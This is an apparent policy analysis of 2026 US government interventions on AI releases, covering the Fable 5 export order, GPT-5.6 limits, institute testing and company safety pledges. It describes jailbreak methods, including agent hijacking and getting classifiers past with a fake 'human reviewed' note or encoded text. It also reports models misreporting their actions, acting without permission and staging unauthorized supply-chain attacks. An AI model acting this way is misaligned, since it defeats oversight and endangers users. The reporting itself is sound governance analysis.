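At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg also reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

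A foreign person here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even someone who lives in the United States or works for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a reporter's post collected by Backlist.

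The shutdown also cut off users the government presumably wanted to help. The National Security Agency had been using the latest Mythos model and lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

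### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the best-known version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Sacks says he has talked to people "inside and outside government" and will set out "what I believe to be true". His account is therefore second-hand, and he has often clashed with Anthropic.

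Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the administration acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request". Sacks added that the order had nothing to do with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and that the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

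A senior official gave Fox Business a similar account and blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day.

Both accounts of the request could be roughly true. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and announced it 18 days after the order. If the training took anything like that long, Anthropic could not have fixed Fable within 90 minutes, and the only way to comply was to withdraw it. Amodei could have offered to work on a repair while refusing to take Fable offline. Officials would then remember a refusal, and Anthropic would remember an offer to help. *Anthropic's AI models are back online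 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also relays Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is therefore fairly likely that Anthropic turned down a request to withdraw the model, and less likely that it refused to repair it.

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks claimed that the Fable jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic described something much smaller in its update of 30 June, saying that Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it.

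Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic was not paying her, reached a similar conclusion. She described what Amazon had found as "the model working as intended" for defensive work, in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

The government's best reply is that Fable was more capable than those other models, so bypassing its safeguards could be more dangerous. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the capability level that Mythos had reached. A better version of Amazon's technique might have extracted much more from Fable. Anthropic tested what the existing technique had extracted, while officials may have been worried about what the next one would extract. On the published evidence, Anthropic seems right about this jailbreak. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the officials have not explained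 why they expected worse.

Concern about China may have been another reason. Semafor's sources said the government suspected a China-linked group of already using the jailbreak, though Nolan notes it was unclear what evidence supported this. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later described a related concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A ban on foreign access makes more sense as a response to this concern than to the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily.

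Critics suspected that the order was revenge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why Commerce had singled out one company. Officials later intervened with OpenAI too, though with a request rather than an order. This is some evidence that they weren't acting purely out of a grudge, because they were getting along with OpenAI and its model was of similar strength.

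### How an export rule reached a hosted model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Customers send it questions over the internet and never receive a copy. To stop customers from using it, the Commerce Department used rules written mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can inform a company by letter, known as an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for blocking semiconductor sales to China, usually to particular customers.

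Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

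The rules apply to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department also had to treat an answer from a hosted model as a release of the model. No earlier export control had done this for a commercial AI model, and lawyers doubt this part of the legal argument most.

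Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit the definition of technology best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would mostly affect the company's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A recipe for soup would not, so this theory struggles to justify a ban on every answer.
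- **Any access at all.** This matches what the letter did, but BIS has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

BIS said as much in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, but it doesn't prove that they were right, because Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has.

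*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, adds an argument based on how the rules treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source. The government might argue that rivals can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay replies that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

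The rule on military intelligence has a different weakness, which is that it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds "without precedent". The letter also didn't identify which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

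Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls its case persuasive, because officials who fear that a jailbreak will give foreign persons dangerous capabilities have good reason to stop access before settling the technical argument. This is a good argument for having such a power, but a weaker one for the claim that Congress granted it in 2018.

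No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department can use the same legal theory again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic itself complied with the order and negotiated, and another company trying to keep a launch date may also prefer negotiating to suing.

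Even if the theory is sound, the power concerns only foreign persons, so a company that could reliably identify American users could keep serving them. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't do this at short notice. Lutnick's reported remark, "That's the point", suggests that he wanted the shutdown anyway, which would be hard to defend in court because the rules he cited don't forbid sales to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised business customers to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their tools call the model automatically. Once enough companies have done that, a similar order might remove a model from most of the world but leave it on sale in the United States.

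Commerce could send such a letter about the model due to launch in three weeks as easily before the launch as after it. But the letter to Anthropic also covered the company's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, so an early order could slow the repair.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff traveled to Washington that weekend, and the two sides began meeting daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

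On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The answers would clear up much of what is still unknown about the evaluators' role. The members requested a reply by 26 June, but none appears to be public.

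On that date Lutnick partly lifted the order. He wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor reports that more than 100 American institutions could use it again, and that the letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. The less restricted model came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. Fable 5, which had been open to anyone, remained unavailable.

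The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupted ordinary customers' harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the clearest public statement of CAISI's opinion, but it comes from a company with a strong interest in a good review. If it is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary. Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view, so it may not have been available to Lutnick on 12 June.

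### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments on the day the controls ended. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

1. **Early access.** When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give selected government partners expanded early access to it and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them.
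2. **Information about jailbreaks and misuse.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant problems, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its reports on malicious users before publication, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up.
3. **Resources for joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
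4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tools and tests.

The first commitment is more useful to an evaluator than the vague 2024 promise of access to "major new models" because it covers the safeguards and provides people to answer questions, but it still doesn't specify a number of days. The second commitment could matter a good deal after a launch, since officials would hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic before they heard of it from Amazon.

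None of the four obliges Anthropic to wait. The government had just taken the company's best product off the market, so its negotiating position was about as strong as it could hope for. Even then, the published result was more testing and more information, and Anthropic kept the release decision. Lutnick may have obtained more in private. In his letter of 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and nobody has explained what "releases" covers.

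### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Both OpenAI and the administration considered the model roughly equal to Mythos, a source told Gold.

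On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

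Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. One source said that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Altman told his staff that a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, The Information reports. Even if officials meant the request to be voluntary, OpenAI could have complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic and did not want to risk the consequences of refusing.

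OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 partners. They could get it through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, among other routes, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more cautiously in public than Altman had in a memo to staff. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the public announcement, refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like sending officials a list. Altman's memo had described the government as approving customers individually. In the announcement, OpenAI also objected that such a process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

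Officials had told OpenAI that they supported a wider launch soon, unless further testing raised concerns. CAISI did that testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

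A White House official denied that there had been any green light, saying that companies need no permission. This accurately describes the June executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval, or with the official who said in June that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release.

### Who acted

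| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concern | Amazon's researchers, after launch | White House officials who had previewed the model |
| Who intervened | The Commerce Secretary, after calls involving the White House and Treasury | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary also involved |
| Means | An order backed by civil and criminal penalties | A request |
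| Company's response | Disputed the finding, but obeyed the order | Objected, but agreed |
| Period without general access | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| CAISI's known part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model before the wider launch |

Cabinet members and White House staff made the decisions in both cases. They were able to stop one model within a day and slow another with a request. In practice, then, Washington has the means to hold back a dangerous model, whatever the legal theory.

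It is much less clear whether an evaluator could have prompted the order. The US government and UK AISI tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic went ahead. A private company raised the alarm, and its chief executive could reach senior officials directly. An evaluator with the same finding might have had the same effect, but only if someone like Lutnick or Bessent had listened. If Anthropic described CAISI's opinion accurately, the order may even have gone against it.

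The GPT-5.6 case is somewhat more encouraging for CAISI. Officials were already holding the model back and had made the wider launch depend on further testing, so for those 13 days, advice to keep waiting would probably have counted for a lot. But CAISI's influence came from the White House's earlier decision to restrict the model. The test results also apparently gave CAISI no reason to object, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the model had failed.

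An evaluator may have privately advised against release in either case. Neither the companies nor the government has published CAISI's reports, and the House members' question about who prepared the evaluations is still unanswered. But OpenAI and Anthropic both complained publicly about the process, and neither mentioned an evaluator advising against its launch. Anthropic would also have had trouble claiming CAISI's support on 30 June if CAISI had told it not to release Fable three weeks earlier.

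In the three-week case, the institute would have the best chance of delaying the launch if it got its finding to the Commerce Secretary or the National Cyber Director beforehand. The events of June give little reason to expect a delay if the institute advises only the company.

The interventions may also make evaluators' work harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the Anthropic order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had offered its model for testing before launch and still lost it. Anthropic then promised more access, which suggests that pressure may make a company more open, at least for a while, but a company with nothing yet to lose might show the government less.

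### Testing in the United States first

In September, the National Cyber Director asked that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The request concerns only the order of testing, but it could leave UK AISI no time to test a model before release. If a company plans to launch in three weeks and American agencies take all of that time, UK AISI would get the model on launch day. Its advice could still lead to a fix, but it would come too late to delay the release. If the American tests took two weeks, UK AISI would have one week to find a serious problem and persuade the company to wait.

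The policy may also remove a useful second opinion. Evaluators miss things, and a company is less likely to dismiss a finding that two institutes reached separately. The American government understandably wants to be the first to see a model that might expose weaknesses in its own networks. That would justify giving its agencies a head start, but not keeping British evaluators out until the launch.

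UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also submitted Astra for American review, but neither side has disclosed whether reviewers asked for changes or more time.

Even less is public about the autumn's other launches. There seems to be no detailed account of an American government review of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, or of the Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 models that were on the market by 19 November. Agencies may still have reviewed them, because the August framework lets both sides keep a review secret.

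Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* predicted in August that a voluntary process would probably have no force. The June interventions cast doubt on this, because officials had plenty of power before the framework existed. But they used it on models already in the news. If an evaluator objected to one of the autumn models and the company launched anyway, the public would probably not have heard about it.

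## Whether companies keep voluntary promises that cost them something

Companies have a fairly good record of fixing flaws that government testers report to them. The inequality from the discussion of leverage predicts this, because most of those fixes were cheap. In the three-week case, the institute would be asking the company to delay a launch, which costs far more.

Companies have a short and mixed record of keeping voluntary promises that go against their interests. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to pause under it. OpenAI shelved a model in September after its own tests went badly. No company is yet publicly known to have given up a launch because CAISI or UK AISI advised it to.

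### Repairs after government testing

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. Its testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads while it works. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

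CAISI had early access to the product, but OpenAI writes that the team "later red-teamed the released system", so the testers probably found the flaws after the launch. If so, OpenAI never had to choose between fixing them and launching on time. It also had its own reason to fix them quickly, since they endangered its customers.

UK AISI had been working with OpenAI since May on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. They met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches in July and August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In one group of flaws, harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, enforcing its policies better and training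 its classifiers further.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of these repairs came before the launches. It presents the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any single launch, and argues that this can achieve more than a one-off test before release. This approach may well be better for finding flaws, but it means nobody has to decide, on a particular day, whether the remaining flaws are serious enough to delay the product.

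Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they kept testing afterward. In one attack, the testers got an exchange past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic decided that blocking that attack alone would not be enough and restructured its safeguards.

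The restructuring probably took more work than any other repair that either company describes, and is good evidence that Anthropic takes the institutes' technical findings seriously. But neither company mentions postponing a launch to make a repair. When Anthropic published its account, both models were already on the market, and the company was still using one recent universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

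All of this comes from the companies whose products had the flaws. Both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refer readers to the companies' posts and add no findings of their own. Even UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger reached the public through OpenAI.

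The repairs probably happened as described, because the institutes are unlikely to have referred readers to accounts they knew to be false. The selection of what to report is less trustworthy, because a company can leave out a recommendation it rejected, and an institute that needs access to the company's next model has a reason not to mention it.

These accounts suggest that in the three-week case, the company would quickly start repairing its classifier. They don't help much in predicting what it would do if the repair took five weeks.

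### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies could show they had kept their promises.

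The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. With 16 companies, that made 480 judgments. Two of the researchers scored each one separately, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The two agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

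The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only a few months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three indicators, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies, with at most two points each, could earn no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where half of the companies scored zero. This is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

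Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their 2024 memoranda with the institute that became CAISI. Google and Microsoft made the same promise in July 2023 but did not sign testing agreements with CAISI until May 2026.

A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. In other respects the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did things that worked against it, and gave companies that make no audio or image models full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images.

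A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, either. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but those reports are also good advertising. The companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed later scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report within six months what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise made a difference.

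The main limitation for an evaluator is that the companies promised to test their models before release, but not to hold back a model that did badly. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed a launch, so a company could get a perfect score while ignoring every recommendation against release.

### The 2024 dispute over early access in Britain

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies had made another promise, to let governments test new models before release. This was supposed to give UK AISI access to the models before the public. The agreement was a short statement by the session's chair, and it left the details open.

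The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know which tests the institute was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. People close to them told the newspaper that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results.

In April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their next models, although both were about to release them. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test by the institute. Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had allowed anything close to such a test, for its Gemini models.

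The companies that responded did not reject pre-deployment testing outright. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that it was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice, and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

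Clegg had a reasonable point about duplicated tests, but the companies had accepted praise for a promise before working out whether they could keep it. They did better later that year. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December.

The episode also shows why Wang and colleagues' scores need careful reading, since their study deliberately excluded press reports. Google got no point for sharing information with government, even though Politico's sources said it had given UK AISI more than its competitors had.

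Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that if a company refuses to give UK AISI early access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The 2024 dispute became known because people talked to reporters.

Giving evaluators access to a model burdens a company much less than delaying its release. Access takes some staff time and carries a risk of leaks, but the launch date can stay the same. If several companies hesitated over access, an institute shouldn't assume they would readily accept advice to wait. Still, part of the reluctance came from uncertainty about the procedure, and companies might be more willing to accept a delay if they knew in advance how long it could last.

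### The Seoul promise to stop

In May 2024, a few weeks after the Politico story, sixteen companies made a much stronger promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

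This is probably the closest that leading companies have come to promising governments that they would hold back a dangerous model. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments mention outside evaluations, including those by a company's home government, but the company only has to consider them as appropriate. If CAISI concluded that a model had passed a threshold and the company disagreed, the company could release the model without admitting it had broken its word.

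The companies have mostly kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks and note that they influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Even if all 12 signed at Seoul, the count leaves out at least eight of the 20 signatories.

The promise to stop is harder to assess, because no company appears to have publicly invoked it. Perhaps no model has passed a threshold that safeguards couldn't deal with, or perhaps a company found reasons to conclude that its model was just below one. Rost cites a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that found no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart.

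In the most prominent accusation so far, 60 British parliamentarians said in August 2025 that Google DeepMind had violated the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. But according to Time magazine, Google shared the model with UK AISI only after its release. The commitments don't require a government test before launch, so both sides could claim to be right, and no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute.

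Rost therefore rates accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing", though his ratings are one analyst's judgment. He rates the ability to correct mistakes higher, because several companies have delayed or restricted a model after their own evaluations.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had already made a promise much like the one companies made there, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. More capable models would need stricter safeguards, set in steps called AI Safety Levels. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

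The policy did require extra work from Anthropic, which built new classifiers to meet the third level, which mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons. The company put the safeguards into effect in May 2025. That month it also made the third level slightly easier to meet. Previously, the only insiders its security standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, while Rost reports that outside observers thought the revised policy weakened several commitments.

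On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old approach had run into three problems:

- **The tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
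- **Governments had not followed.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Federal policy instead moved toward competitiveness and growth.
- **The next safeguards might be impossible for one company.** A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

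Competition drove much of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

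Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. A footnote in the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think the company was unlikely to pause even under that policy, so they prefer an honest statement to a pledge it wouldn't follow. They still see a loss, because launching without adequate safeguards would have embarrassed Anthropic more under the old pledge. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

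People disagree about how binding the pledge had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself, and that the company is responsible for this. In the discussion under it, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees explicitly describing the policy as a commitment people should hold the company to. Another argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

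The critics are right that a pledge is worth much less if the company can remove it when it becomes inconvenient. But Anthropic made the change publicly, gave its reasons, and did so before it had reached the higher levels. That is better than declaring a dangerous model safe to avoid a pause. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy encouraged such declarations, since passing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. An outside evaluator is useful because a pause wouldn't hurt its business, so it has less reason to rate a model just below the threshold.

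Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they have no written pledge to cite when they think it should stop.

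If CAISI had found a model inadequately protected in January 2026, it could have told Anthropic that the company's own policy required a pause. In March, it would have had to persuade Anthropic that pausing was a good idea. Anthropic might have answered that its competitors would carry on, as Kaplan argued about pausing in general. That answer is weaker if CAISI gives the same advice to every company with a similar model. The same reasoning supports a law that binds everyone, which Anthropic was asking for by June.

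### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent example of a company accepting a cost for safety is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the release after internal tests.

In some of those tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. But GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to give up before finishing a task, an improvement that OpenAI found difficult to get without the overreach.

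Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. The Free Press Journal calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

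OpenAI gave up a planned product shortly before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want something new to show. This counts against the view that companies never let safety interfere with a launch. How much OpenAI lost is unknown, but the loss was smaller because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, and kept working on the model behind the dropped product. By 19 November it had two versions of GPT-6.2 on the market.

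The faults would also have bothered customers. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants to know what the agent did, and doesn't want it using outside services without permission. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another embarrassing incident could easily have hurt it more than a canceled launch. The company would have less commercial reason to delay a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because most customers would never notice the danger.

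Above all, OpenAI was acting on its own finding. Nothing in the reports suggests that CAISI or UK AISI recommended shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's staff chose the tests, decided how good the results had to be and knew the model well enough to judge whether the faults were real. In the three-week case, the company would have to accept an institute's tests, its standard for the results and its judgment of the faults, possibly while the company's own engineers disagreed.

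Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn GPT-6 Astra in response. This wasn't defiance, since UK AISI is not known to have asked for a withdrawal and the attacks took place only in simulation. But in the same month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests and kept GPT-6 Astra on sale after UK AISI's tests raised a related concern.

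Better evidence would be a company that believed its model was ready but delayed its release because an institute disagreed. The closest example is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, but the White House, not an institute, requested the limits.

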